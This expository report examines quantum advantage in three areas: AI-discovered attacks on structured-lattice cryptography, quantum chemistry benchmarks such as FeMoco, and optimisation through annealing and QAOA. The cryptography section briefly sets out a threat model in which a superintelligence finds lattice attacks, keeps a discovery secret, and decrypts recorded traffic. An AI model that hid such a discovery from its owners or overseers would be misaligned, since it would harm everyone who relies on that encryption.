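CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time. For large degrees, they are much slower than the quantum algorithm. A quantum computer therefore appears to offer a superpolynomial advantage on this problem. An AI discovered this advantage after specialists had missed it, which supports the idea that the list of very large quantum speedups is short partly because people have searched so little.

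### How cryptographers judged the result

NIST (2026) assessed the research within three days, said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and told organizations to move to them faster. CIRG agrees that the move should continue, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve keys with far fewer operations than the new attack needs. But it also expects the attack to improve soon, and says it is unknown whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

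Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, is more critical of the standards. In 2022 he asked why NIST would accept extra structure just to save space, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Before the paper came out, he wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After reading it, he qualified this in an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He recommends commentary by the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert and stresses that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank.

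Anthropic told Reuters that the finding had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major standards. This is compatible with NIST's statement, because NIST was judging the existing attack, while Anthropic was also considering later versions of it.

### Whether a superintelligence would find more

No one has proved that any of these codes is safe from a fast attack. Checking a guess at a private key is easy, so a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break all of them, with or without a quantum computer. Confidence in them has to rest on failed attacks and on how little each code gives an attacker to exploit.

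The 2026 results make past failures to find attacks less reassuring. AI systems well short of superintelligence found HAWK's symmetry and the structured-lattice algorithm, which specialists had missed. Both results exploited regularity in the lattice. A superintelligence could run thousands of such searches at once and combine ideas from distant parts of mathematics. It could also improve the structured-lattice algorithm, whose enormous constant factors nobody has had much time to reduce.

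The best reply is that the AI system that weakened structured lattices found no better attack on unstructured ones, though it may not have been capable enough. Defenders can use AI too, and in HAWK's case they found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. They would lose much of that benefit if an attacker kept a discovery secret.

The codes differ greatly in what they expose:

| Family | Examples | Regularity an attacker could use | Largest known quantum gain |
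|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring and discrete logarithms | RSA, elliptic curves | A repeating pattern | Exponential time falls to polynomial on elliptic curves; nearly as large a gain on RSA |
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FN-DSA | Linear equations with shifted copies | Quasi-polynomial in the degree, at fixed rank |
| Unstructured lattices | FrodoKEM | Linear equations | Less than quadratic |
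| Error-correcting codes | Classic McEliece, HQC | Linear equations; HQC also has shifted copies | About quadratic at most |
| Hash functions | SLH-DSA | None intended | Quadratic |

The standard attack on unstructured lattices is sieving, which repeatedly combines lattice points to find shorter and shorter ones. In 2021 André Chailloux and Johanna Loyer reduced the number of steps it takes on a quantum computer to about $2^{0.257d}$ in $d$ dimensions, compared with $2^{0.292d}$ on a classical computer. This quantum speedup is much smaller than the one Grover's algorithm provides on blind search.

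Of these families, hash-based signatures seem the most likely to survive a superintelligence with a quantum computer. A superintelligence could study a hash function's inner workings, as the attacks on weakened ciphers show, but designers can add more rounds or longer outputs with little overhead. Structured lattices look the riskiest. Unstructured lattices probably fall in between, because Regev's link leaves open a possible quantum attack that hash functions don't face.

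### Preparing for a code to fail

Much of the world already depends on structured lattices. Ryan lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and most web servers among the systems that support ML-KEM, which is built on them. Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large share of web traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 for using only post-quantum cryptography, because AI is speeding up research.

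Securing encryption is more urgent than securing signatures, because attackers can store traffic now and decrypt it later, while a forged signature is useful only as long as people trust the scheme behind it. A medical record sent in 2027 that must stay private for 30 years needs a key exchange that will hold until 2057. Switching to a stronger key exchange in 2040 would protect new messages but not the recorded one. A superintelligence could thus get information from old recordings long after everyone had upgraded.

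One protection is a hybrid, which derives the shared key from two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. This guards against a classical attack on ML-KEM, but a quantum computer would easily break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only ML-KEM. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If ML-KEM were paired with Classic McEliece, for example, an attacker with a quantum computer would still have to break two schemes, though the smallest McEliece public key is about 261,000 bytes.

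CIRG also advises new users to choose the highest security level their application can support. For ML-KEM this means rank 4 instead of 2, which makes Anthropic's algorithm much slower. CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly, and wants NIST to standardize more varied schemes even if they are less efficient. Ryan tells people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake while changing keys in a hurry is a greater risk than the new attack.

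### What would settle the matter

A convincing attack would show that a post-quantum scheme does not hold. For structured lattices, the clearest warning would be an algorithm whose number of operations grew much more slowly with the rank, followed by an estimate that breaking ML-KEM would take fewer than the roughly $2^{128}$ operations existing attacks need. For unstructured lattices, it would be a correct polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem that tolerates faulty samples.

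Nobody is close to proving that ML-KEM is secure. Proving that no classical computer can break it in polynomial time, as its parameters grow, would also prove that P differs from NP. Ruling out quantum attacks would require an even stronger result, and neither proof would necessarily apply to the key sizes people use.

Until then, the most useful evidence will come from determined but failed attempts to break these systems. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put into each. If a much more capable AI searched for an attack on a code and found none, that would be better evidence that the code is secure than decades of human review, as long as the AI's owner had no reason to hide a success.

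## Whether quantum computers would transform chemistry and materials science

Shor's algorithm will lose most of its value once RSA and elliptic-curve systems are replaced. Simulating quantum physics, the other well-established source of very large speedups, is useful regardless of which cryptography people use. Richard Feynman gave the basic argument in 1981. A row of $n$ interacting magnets, each pointing up or down, behaves like $n$ qubits. A classical computer needs $2^n$ amplitudes to store the row's state directly, while a quantum computer needs only $n$ qubits.

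The same scheme works for electrons. Chemists describe a molecule by its orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons, and two qubits per orbital can record which of the two places are full. A molecule with 76 relevant orbitals therefore takes 152 qubits, whose state has about $6 \times 10^{45}$ amplitudes.

Feynman's argument rules out only the most direct classical method. Most molecules have states much simpler than the worst case, and chemists have spent decades learning what they can leave out of their calculations. The gain from a quantum computer depends on how often those shortcuts fail.

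### Following motion step by step

The Hamiltonian, $H$, is the mathematical operator that represents a system's energy. It also determines how the system changes, since applying $e^{-iHt}$ to the starting state gives the state after a time $t$. $H$ is a sum of simple parts, such as the repulsion between two electrons. A quantum computer can easily simulate the effect of any one part, but simulating all of them together is harder because the result depends on the order in which they act.

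The oldest solution is to divide the time into $r$ short steps, called Trotter steps, and apply the parts in turn within each one. With two parts, $A$ and $B$:

$$e^{-i(A+B)t} \approx \left(e^{-iAt/r}\, e^{-iBt/r}\right)^r$$

The error is at most $t^2/(2r)$ times the size of $AB - BA$, which measures how much the order of $A$ and $B$ matters. For one magnet in two fields at right angles, in suitable units, this bound is $t^2/r$. With $t = 1$, a hundred steps keep the error below 0.01 and a thousand keep it below 0.001.

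A newer method, qubitization, avoids dividing the time into short steps. The programmer writes $H$ as a weighted sum of operations that a circuit can perform, with weights that add to $\lambda$. Extra qubits in a superposition select among these operations, so one circuit applies $H/\lambda$ as part of a larger operation. Alternating this circuit with a reflection, as in Grover's algorithm, turns each possible energy $E$ into a rotation by the angle $\arccos(E/\lambda)$. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to $\lambda t$, so researchers try to rewrite $H$ to make $\lambda$ smaller.

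### Reading off an energy

Phase estimation is a procedure for finding a molecule's energy with a quantum computer. If the molecule has a definite energy $E$, its motion only multiplies its state by $e^{-iEt}$, which can be pictured as an arrow turning at a speed set by the energy. Measuring the molecule doesn't reveal the turning, so the computer compares different running times. It puts $m$ extra qubits into a superposition of the numbers from 0 to $2^m - 1$ and, for each number, lets the molecule evolve for that many steps. A Fourier transform on the extra qubits then gives the arrow's speed, much as it gives the period in Shor's algorithm. With three extra qubits and an arrow that makes 3/8 of a turn per step, the result is 3 every time.

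Chemists usually aim to calculate energies to within 1.6 thousandths of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy), or about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in the energy barrier of a reaction changes its predicted speed about fivefold, and an error five times as large changes it more than 4,000-fold. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula $\pi\lambda/(2\sigma)$ for the number of steps needed to reach a precision of $\sigma$, so ten times the precision takes ten times as long. If $\lambda$ were 100 hartrees, a precision of 0.001 hartrees would take about 157,000 steps.

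Phase estimation can return only energies that are present in the starting state. If the lowest-energy state, or ground state, makes up a fraction $p$ of the starting state (measured by squared amplitude), each run finds the ground-state energy with probability $p$, so the computer needs about $1/p$ runs.

### Why motion and ground states differ

Quantum computers are well suited to simulating motion, and there is a strong case that they can do it exponentially faster than classical computers. Any quantum program can be rewritten as the motion of particles with simple interactions, so a fast classical method for simulating all such motion could also run Shor's algorithm and break RSA. Particular kinds of motion can still be easy for classical computers to simulate, such as that of heavy atoms, which often move almost as classical objects do.

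Finding a ground state is QMA-hard in general, so most theorists expect that even quantum computers can't always do it quickly. The hardest cases may not matter to chemists, since a material that can't reach its ground state in nature will be found in some other state. But a quantum computer still has to start from a state that has reasonable overlap with the ground state. Most chemical calculations concern ground states, where the case for quantum computers is weaker.

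### The nitrogenase benchmark

The best-studied example is nitrogenase, an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Fertiliser factories need high temperatures and pressures to do the same. The reaction takes place at the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, nine sulphur atoms, one molybdenum atom and one carbon atom. In 2017 Markus Reiher and colleagues proposed simulating FeMoco on a quantum computer and made the first estimate of the computing resources this would take.

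Their model had 54 orbitals. Li, Li and Dattani (2018), in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase*, found that it did not represent the real cluster's electrons well, and proposed one with 76. Low and colleagues list the falling estimates for both:

| Year of estimate | Logical qubits, 54 orbitals | Toffoli gates, 54 orbitals | Logical qubits, 76 orbitals | Toffoli gates, 76 orbitals |
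|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 111 | 50 trillion | – | – |
| 2019 | 3,320 | 95 billion | 3,628 | 120 billion |
| 2020 | 2,142 | 5.3 billion | 2,196 | 32 billion |
| 2025 | 1,137 | 341 million | 1,459 | 999 million |

At 27.5 microseconds per gate, the speed assumed earlier for blind search, the 2017 design would take 44 years, while the 2025 design for the same model would take 2.6 hours. For the 76-orbital model, *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) estimates that the 2025 design would take 8.7 hours on 4.4 million physical qubits, and reduces the time to 7.8 hours.

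Newer estimates put the number of physical qubits far lower. Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, pack logical qubits more tightly on the same kind of superconducting hardware. Their 54-orbital calculation would take just under a month on 89,000 qubits or 1.1 hours on 1.1 million. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, assume "cat qubits", which almost never flip between 0 and 1 by mistake and so need protection mainly against one other kind of error. They estimate 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for the 54-orbital model, and 7,462 qubits and 3.3 days for the 76-orbital model.

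These figures cover one run and, like most such estimates, assume a perfect starting state. Explaining how the enzyme works would take many runs, because each stage of the reaction has its own structure and energy.

### The search for an exponential advantage

Garnet Chan and 17 coauthors, including quantum computing researchers at Google and Amazon, examined the assumption about starting states in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Their study supplies one of the arguments for the small-gain view. They point out that an exponential advantage on ground-state problems requires both that a good starting state be easy to prepare and that every classical method take exponential time. These requirements are in tension, because whatever makes a molecule's ground state easy to prepare may also make its energy easy to calculate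 classically.

The first requirement was tested on iron-sulphur clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, with FeMoco among the largest. The simplest starting state, which assigns each electron to one orbital, had a share of the ground state that shrank exponentially with the number of metal atoms. For FeMoco this share was only about $10^{-7}$, so about ten million runs would be needed.

Another way to prepare the state is to start with an easier system and slowly change it into the real one. In a reduced, 24-qubit model of the two-iron cluster, the time this took varied by a factor of 100 million depending on the starting system. Preparation was faster than phase estimation only when the starting system already included nearly all the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits.

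Lee and colleagues then examined how the computation required by classical methods grows with system size. For chains of up to 120 carbon atoms, the computation required by a standard accurate method grew almost in proportion to chain length. For a simplified magnet with up to 1,000 sites, the computation per site and the relative error stayed nearly constant. Based on these results, they advised against assuming that quantum computers have an exponential advantage across chemistry.

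This leaves much open. They did not study motion, and they accept that particular molecules might be exceptions. Simplified magnets are also easier to simulate than real materials with the same kind of physics. Low and colleagues add that for many interesting molecules, a modest classical calculation gives an excellent starting state but not an accurate enough energy. A quantum computer could then use that state to calculate the energy more accurately.

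FeMoco and one related cluster are the largest iron-sulphur clusters found in nature. So for this family of molecules, the amount of computation needed at the sizes that exist matters more than how it grows at larger sizes.

### The classical answer for FeMoco

In January 2026 Chan's group calculated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model of FeMo-cofactor on classical computers (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They found that the cluster looks complicated mainly because many fairly simple states are candidates for the lowest energy. The magnetic directions of its iron atoms can combine in 35 ways, and the possible placements of the remaining electrons bring the number of starting guesses to 78,750. The team ran a rough calculation on every guess, a more accurate one on the best 840 and the most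 demanding ones on two or three.

The calculations used two methods that fail for different reasons. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) is less accurate when distant parts of a molecule are strongly entangled, while coupled cluster theory is less accurate when the true state is far from its simple starting guess. The two methods gave −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartrees. The cautious estimate of the error is 0.002 hartrees, close to chemical accuracy.

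The DMRG part took 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the Frontier supercomputer could do it in 46 seconds if it ran at full efficiency, compared with 8.6 hours for the 2025 quantum design. Real programs run below full efficiency. *exa-dmrg* (2026) reports that in a different DMRG calculation on FeMoco, using eight times as many graphics processors made each pass only 5.3 times faster.

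The classical answer also depends on extrapolation, with no proven limit on the error. Reaching chemical accuracy without extrapolating would take 22.9 hours on an ideal Frontier supercomputer, so a quantum computer could still be a useful check. Kroell and colleagues accept the result and treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs, not as evidence of quantum advantage.

The same insight also helps quantum computers. Zhai and colleagues found a simple starting state with an overlap of about 0.45 with their best approximation to the ground state. If any state within chemical accuracy of the lowest energy counts as a success, a few runs should be enough, rather than ten million. Understanding the molecule reduced the computing needed for both calculations, which fits the argument about starting states. A superintelligence would presumably have many more insights like this, and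 could use them on classical chips immediately.

### Comparing prices

In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of using quantum and classical computers on seven models of molecules that quantum researchers often propose as targets. They assumed that a machine with millions of trapped-ion qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, which is generous because a 36-qubit machine costs that much now. Classical computers were still cheaper for six of the seven models. In the closest of those six cases, the quantum price would have to fall to $1,388 an hour to match the classical cost.

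FeMoco was the exception, with a quantum run that would take 33 hours and cost about $230,000, while the classical estimates range from about $24,000 to $400,000, depending on the method of extrapolation. Size was a poor guide to difficulty, since one iron-sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals was far harder for classical methods than a ruthenium catalyst with 100.

Koh and colleagues also found errors in published classical results for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. One reference energy was too high by 0.032 hartrees, 20 times chemical accuracy, even though the calculation had passed its usual convergence test. Such errors are a good reason to have an independent method, but a quantum computer that took its starting state from the faulty calculation would probably have repeated the mistake. In the two cases Koh and colleagues checked, such states had a squared overlap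 of less than $10^{-10}$ with the better solution.

### What classical computers and AI already do

Most calculations in chemistry use density functional theory. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a molecule's ground-state energy depends only on its electron density, which needs just three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximations. Google DeepMind and Microsoft trained neural networks to supply better ones, in 2021 and 2025 respectively.

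The approximations are least reliable when electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that no single assignment of electrons to orbitals comes close to the true state, or that many very different ones have almost the same energy. Strong correlation is common in clusters of metal atoms. Zhai and colleagues note that predictions for FeMoco are extremely sensitive to the choice of formula. Recent studies using the approximations had settled on one magnetic arrangement of the iron atoms. The more accurate calculations found that, within the model, another family of arrangements is just as low in energy, though most of those studies had not ranked it among the lowest.

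A neural wavefunction models electron correlation directly. The network takes an arrangement of the electrons as input and outputs its amplitude. Training requires no examples and adjusts the network to make the energy as low as possible. In *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025), such a network matched the best available energy for a two-iron cluster to well within chemical accuracy. That cluster is small enough to solve exactly by other means. Koh and colleagues cite a 2026 calculation in which Honghui Shang's team applied a related network, combined with a random-sampling method, to FeMoco. The calculation ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes.

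Sampling methods also have problems. *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials describe iron-sulfur* (2026) tested a leading one on iron-sulphur clusters and found that its energies got worse as the starting guesses apparently got better. Improving the starting guess, the usual way to improve the method, therefore can't be trusted for these clusters.

Learned force fields are much faster than any of these methods. They predict the forces on atoms from the atoms' positions, without calculating what the electrons do, and can follow thousands of atoms as they move. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a training set of more than 100 million density functional calculations. A network trained on it reproduces the errors of density functional theory.

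AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't simulate electrons at all. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already measured, and it succeeded on a problem that many people had expected to need enormous physical simulations. This approach can do little for a new class of material with no comparable collection of measurements.

### Where quantum data could help

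The training data that Spiropulu and Neven hope for would matter most where density functional theory fails, but a quantum computer could not supply much of it. At 8.6 hours each, 100 million calculations would take one machine about 98,000 years. A more realistic plan would be to train a model on data that takes little computation to produce, then correct it with a few hundred or a few thousand accurate energies. Classical calculations like the one on FeMoco could also provide some of these energies.

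In an early example of this partnership, Provazza, Knitter and colleagues at the quantum computing company IonQ trained a neural wavefunction on measurements from a quantum computer to model a reaction with a nickel catalyst (*Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, 2026). The standard way of using the same noisy measurements gave badly wrong energies. The network filtered out enough of the noise to recover the result an error-free quantum computer would have given, and it cut the estimated classical computation by about 99%. The experiment shows that AI can make noisy quantum data usable, but not that classical methods couldn't have produced the same data.

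The case for quantum data is strongest when electrons are moving or in excited states, as when they absorb light or react to a sudden disturbance. Shirobokov and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to simulate the fusion problem described earlier, in which a fast alpha particle slows down in hot hydrogen. They model 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons, and state that no classical method for this is both efficient and systematically improvable.

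Even with a 12-fold saving found by AI agents, one simulation of FeMoco takes 4,338 logical qubits and about 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation needs 500 such simulations. If the gates run in sequence at 27.5 microseconds each, one simulation would take a month and all 500 would take 46 years. Running gates in parallel or using many machines would shorten this. But the problem that has the best theoretical case for a quantum speedup needs about a hundred times more computation per run than FeMoco.

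### Simulations on current hardware

Several groups say that existing machines, without full error correction, have simulated motion that classical computers cannot. In March 2025 the company D-Wave reported that its quantum annealer, a machine specialised for magnet-like problems, had simulated the behaviour of disordered magnets in minutes. It estimated that a supercomputer would need nearly a million years for the largest cases. Within weeks, groups at the Flatiron Institute in New York and at EPFL in Lausanne reproduced some of the results with new classical methods. D-Wave replied that neither group had matched all of its experiments.

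In July 2026, IBM and the software company Algorithmiq announced a simulation of a quantum material whose properties vary from place to place (IBM, 2026). Different classical methods gave conflicting answers, so the team could not check the result against them. They deliberately varied the noise, ran the circuits on several processors and found that the answers stayed stable. This is reasonable evidence that the hardware gave consistent answers, though the test could miss an error shared by all the processors.

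IBM calls the result quantum advantage, but also says more modestly that it "continues to compete with the world's leading classical simulation methods". Eight months after the team posted the problem as a public challenge, no classical method had reliably covered all of it. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that the experiment was one of three for which IBM scientists claimed an advantage and invited others to prove them wrong. The records of D-Wave's experiment and the sampling experiments suggest waiting longer before accepting the claim.

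These researchers chose systems that suit their hardware, and work on actual molecules is at an earlier stage. Davison (2026), in *IBM, Cleveland Clinic in quantum computing world first*, reports the first calculations of their kind on a quantum computer, for nine configurations of a material that could help produce fuel for fusion reactors. In November 2026, Peter Coveney's simulation of more than a million atoms used a quantum computer for part of the work. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, calls it "not quite a quantum triumph yet".

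### What faster simulation would shorten

Raj Hazra, chief executive of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, describes drug discovery as a process in which AI cuts 10,000 candidates to 500 and Quantinuum's machines cut those to five (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A quantum CEO says AI gets 10,000 drug candidates down to 500*). Hazra was promoting a product, and there are reasons to doubt that the last step usually needs a quantum computer. Most drugs are made of light elements, and Lee and colleagues note that classical methods already handle many biological molecules well. How tightly a drug binds depends largely on how the drug, the protein and the surrounding water move, and learned force fields can simulate much of that motion.

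Enzymes with metal atoms are the main exception. Better calculations on cytochrome P450 could help predict how quickly the body will break down a drug, or whether it will turn the drug into something harmful. Chemists could then discard bad candidates before making them.

A new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, and clinical trials account for more than half of that time. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are unsafe. If choosing a molecule took four years and testing it took eight, perfect simulation that made the first stage instant would cut the total by a third. Simulation could save more time if it also helped researchers pick drugs less likely to fail, but many failures come from misunderstanding the disease, which calculating a molecule's energy accurately doesn't correct.

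Materials don't need clinical trials, so simulation could shorten a larger share of the work. A catalyst's speed depends on the energies of the structures it passes through, and calculating 20 of them at 8.6 hours each would take a quantum computer about a week. Chemists could compare hundreds of designs in a few years on one machine, or sooner on several. They would still have to work out how to make the chosen material and test whether it survives heat, impurities and years of use. In the case of nitrogenase, the ground-state energy describes the cluster at rest, but the enzyme works through a series of reactions inside a moving protein. Understanding all of those reactions would explain how bacteria make ammonia, but engineers would still need to design a catalyst that makes it cheaply in a factory.

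## Whether quantum computers help with optimisation

Choosing the best of many options is a much more common task than simulating molecules. Airlines do it when they assign crews, couriers do it when they plan routes, and a superintelligence running factories would do it constantly. Most such problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, so few theorists expect a quantum computer to find the exact best answer quickly in the hardest cases. It might still find better approximate answers, or find good ones sooner, in the cases that arise in practice.

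### Turning a timetable into an energy

Suppose a school has to fit four exams, A, B, C and D, into a morning and an afternoon. Some students take both A and B, others B and C, others C and D, and others D and A. Write $s = +1$ for an exam in the morning and $s = -1$ for one in the afternoon, and define

$$E = s_A s_B + s_B s_C + s_C s_D + s_D s_A$$

A pair in different sessions adds −1 to $E$, and a clash adds +1. Of the 16 possible timetables, two have no clashes ($E = -4$), twelve have two clashes ($E = 0$) and two have four ($E = 4$). The best ones put A and C in one session and B and D in the other.

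This is a small case of Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Physicists call $E$ an energy because the same formula gives the energy of a set of magnets that tend to point in opposite directions. Finding the best timetable means finding the magnets' ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy.

Route problems need more variables. One standard translation uses a yes-or-no variable for each statement of the form "town 3 is the fifth stop", and adds a large energy penalty whenever a town appears twice or a stop is empty. A tour of ten towns then needs 100 variables, which have about $10^{30}$ possible settings. The towns can be visited in only 3.6 million different orders, so the translation can make a problem harder to search.

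### Quantum annealing

A quantum annealer looks for low energies by changing slowly from an easy problem to a hard one. At the start, a strong magnetic field puts every qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, which is the ground state for that field. The machine then weakens the field while strengthening the terms of $E$. According to the adiabatic theorem, a system that changes slowly enough stays in its ground state. For the four exams, the annealer would end in a superposition of the two clash-free timetables, and measuring it would give one of them.

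The time needed for a slow enough run grows roughly like $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the smallest energy gap during the run between the ground state and the next state the system can reach. If the field and $E$ change at a steady rate, the gap for four exams starts at 4, falls to about 1.5 halfway through and returns to 4. For 100 exams in a similar ring, it falls to about 0.06, so the run must be about 600 times longer, which is still polynomial growth.

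On harder problems the gap can shrink exponentially. Late in a run, the energy of a very different arrangement may fall slightly below that of the best one so far, and the system has to switch to it to stay in the ground state. If the two arrangements differ in 40 variables, the field has to flip all 40, and its effect weakens with each flip. If each flip halved the effect, the gap would be around $10^{-12}$ and $1/g^2$ around $10^{24}$. For blind search, where one answer in $N$ has a low energy, the gap falls to about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the best possible schedule only matches Grover's algorithm.

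The arrangements between these two have higher energy and form a barrier. Simulated annealing, a classical method, gets over barriers by accepting random changes that make the answer worse. A quantum system can also tunnel through a barrier, and this works best when the barrier is tall and narrow. In 2002 Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann described an energy function with such a barrier. Quantum annealing takes polynomial time on it, while simulated annealing takes exponential time. Elizabeth Crosson and Aram Harrow later proved that a classical program imitating the tunnelling also takes polynomial time.

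Classical computers can often imitate quantum annealers because many annealers use stoquastic energy functions, whose ground states have no negative amplitudes. The review *Quantum Annealing* (2026) notes that stoquastic systems are probably easier to simulate than quantum systems in general, though not always easy. Theorists have proved superpolynomial advantages for adiabatic methods on some black-box problems, so annealing may help more on problems with the right structure.

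### D-Wave's machines against classical solvers

The Canadian company D-Wave has sold quantum annealers since 2011, and its recent machines have thousands of qubits. In 2014, a team that included Matthias Troyer and Daniel Lidar found no speedup on random problems. In 2015, Google reported that a D-Wave machine was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. Google had designed the problems with tall, narrow barriers, and its researchers acknowledged that other classical methods could solve most problems of that layout faster than the annealer.

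D-Wave's 2025 claim about disordered magnets, described earlier, concerns simulation rather than optimisation. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) changed the field within 7 or 20 nanoseconds, too fast for the magnets to stay in their ground state. The task was to reproduce the resulting disorder. They checked the machine against exact calculations on small cases, such as 64 magnets, and estimated that the classical methods they tried would need exponentially more work on larger ones.

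Classical methods have since caught up on most of the cases that anyone can check. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025), the Flatiron Institute group of Tindall, Mello and colleagues used compressed descriptions of the quantum state that follow the layout of the magnets. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of magnets. D-Wave's researchers replied in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (2025) that such methods did not stay as accurate as predicted. Wiersema, who had co-written D-Wave's original paper, then tested a different method on all four layouts in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026).

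| Layout of the magnets | Classical result |
|---|---|
| Square grid wrapped into a cylinder | Lower error than the annealer (Tindall and colleagues) |
| Diamond lattice | Lower error than the annealer (Tindall and colleagues) |
| Cubic lattice of paired magnets | About the same error (Tindall and colleagues); Wiersema's method struggles at larger sizes |
| Two groups with dense links between them | Close agreement with the annealer on 72 magnets (Wiersema) |

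The largest experiments remain harder to judge, because nobody has an exact answer to compare their results with. Even an undisputed win on this task would not show that the machine finds better timetables.

A second claim does concern optimisation. Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024), in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, measured how long a D-Wave quantum annealer took to come within a set percentage of the lowest energy, which corresponds to the best answer. They used random problems that fitted the chip's wiring, and protected each variable from errors by storing it in three qubits coupled to a fourth. For answers within 1% of the best, the annealer's time grew like $N^{1.69}$ for $N$ variables, compared with $N^{1.93}$ for a leading classical method. Doubling the number of variables therefore made the annealer take 3.2 times as long and the classical method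 3.8 times as long. The classical method scaled better for answers closer to the best.

There are two good reasons to be cautious about this result. The annealing time excludes programming the chip and reading out the answer, and readout can take 200 microseconds per sample, while the anneals lasted between 0.5 and 27 microseconds. Munoz Bauza and Lidar also describe a classical algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with $N$ on a closely related task, although its constant factor is too large for it to be useful.

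Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, ran the same problems on a graphics processor with simulated bifurcation, a classical method that imitates a set of chaotic oscillators. This method scaled about as well as the annealer or better, and it worked on problems with 38,320 variables, compared with the 1,322 that fitted on the annealer's chip. They found one promising case for the annealer, three-dimensional magnet problems, where it scaled better when they counted only annealing time but not when they counted the whole run.

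### QAOA, layer by layer

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann introduced in 2014, runs on a computer with ordinary quantum gates. It starts with an equal superposition of all the answers and applies a number of layers. Each layer has two operations:

1. The first turns the amplitude of each answer, pictured as an arrow, by an angle proportional to its energy. This doesn't yet change any probabilities.
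2. The second partly rotates every qubit, so that amplitude flows between answers that differ in one or more variables. Because of the turned arrows, the flows reinforce each other at some answers and cancel at others.

In the exam example, the best choice of angles for one layer turns the arrows of the clash-free timetables a quarter-turn one way and those of the worst timetables a quarter-turn the other way. A calculation with all 16 amplitudes gives these probabilities:

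| Method | No clashes | Two clashes | Four clashes | Average number of pairs kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 2 |
| QAOA, one layer | 53% | 44% | 3% | 3 |
| QAOA, two layers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |

With enough layers and small angles, QAOA approximates a slow anneal and so approaches the best answer on any problem, but the number of layers may be enormous. Guarantees for a few layers are weak. Farhi's group proved that one layer achieves on average at least 69% of the best cut on networks where every point has three links, while a classical method from 1995 guarantees 88% on every network. Shallow circuits also use only local information, since with $p$ layers the treatment of a link depends only on the part of the network within $p$ steps of it.

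For a few months, QAOA had a better guarantee than any known classical algorithm on a problem about equations with three variables each. Computer scientists then found a classical algorithm with a better guarantee than QAOA's.

Much of the current interest in quantum optimisation comes from measured performance. The low-autocorrelation sequence problem is to find a string of +1s and −1s that looks as unlike shifted copies of itself as possible. Such strings are useful for radar. For each shift, the computer multiplies the overlapping symbols of the string and its copy and adds up the products. The sum of the squares of these totals is the string's energy, which should be as low as possible. For the string $+,+,+,-,+$ the totals are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the energy is 2. Finding the exact minimum becomes infeasible for classical computers at around 100 symbols.

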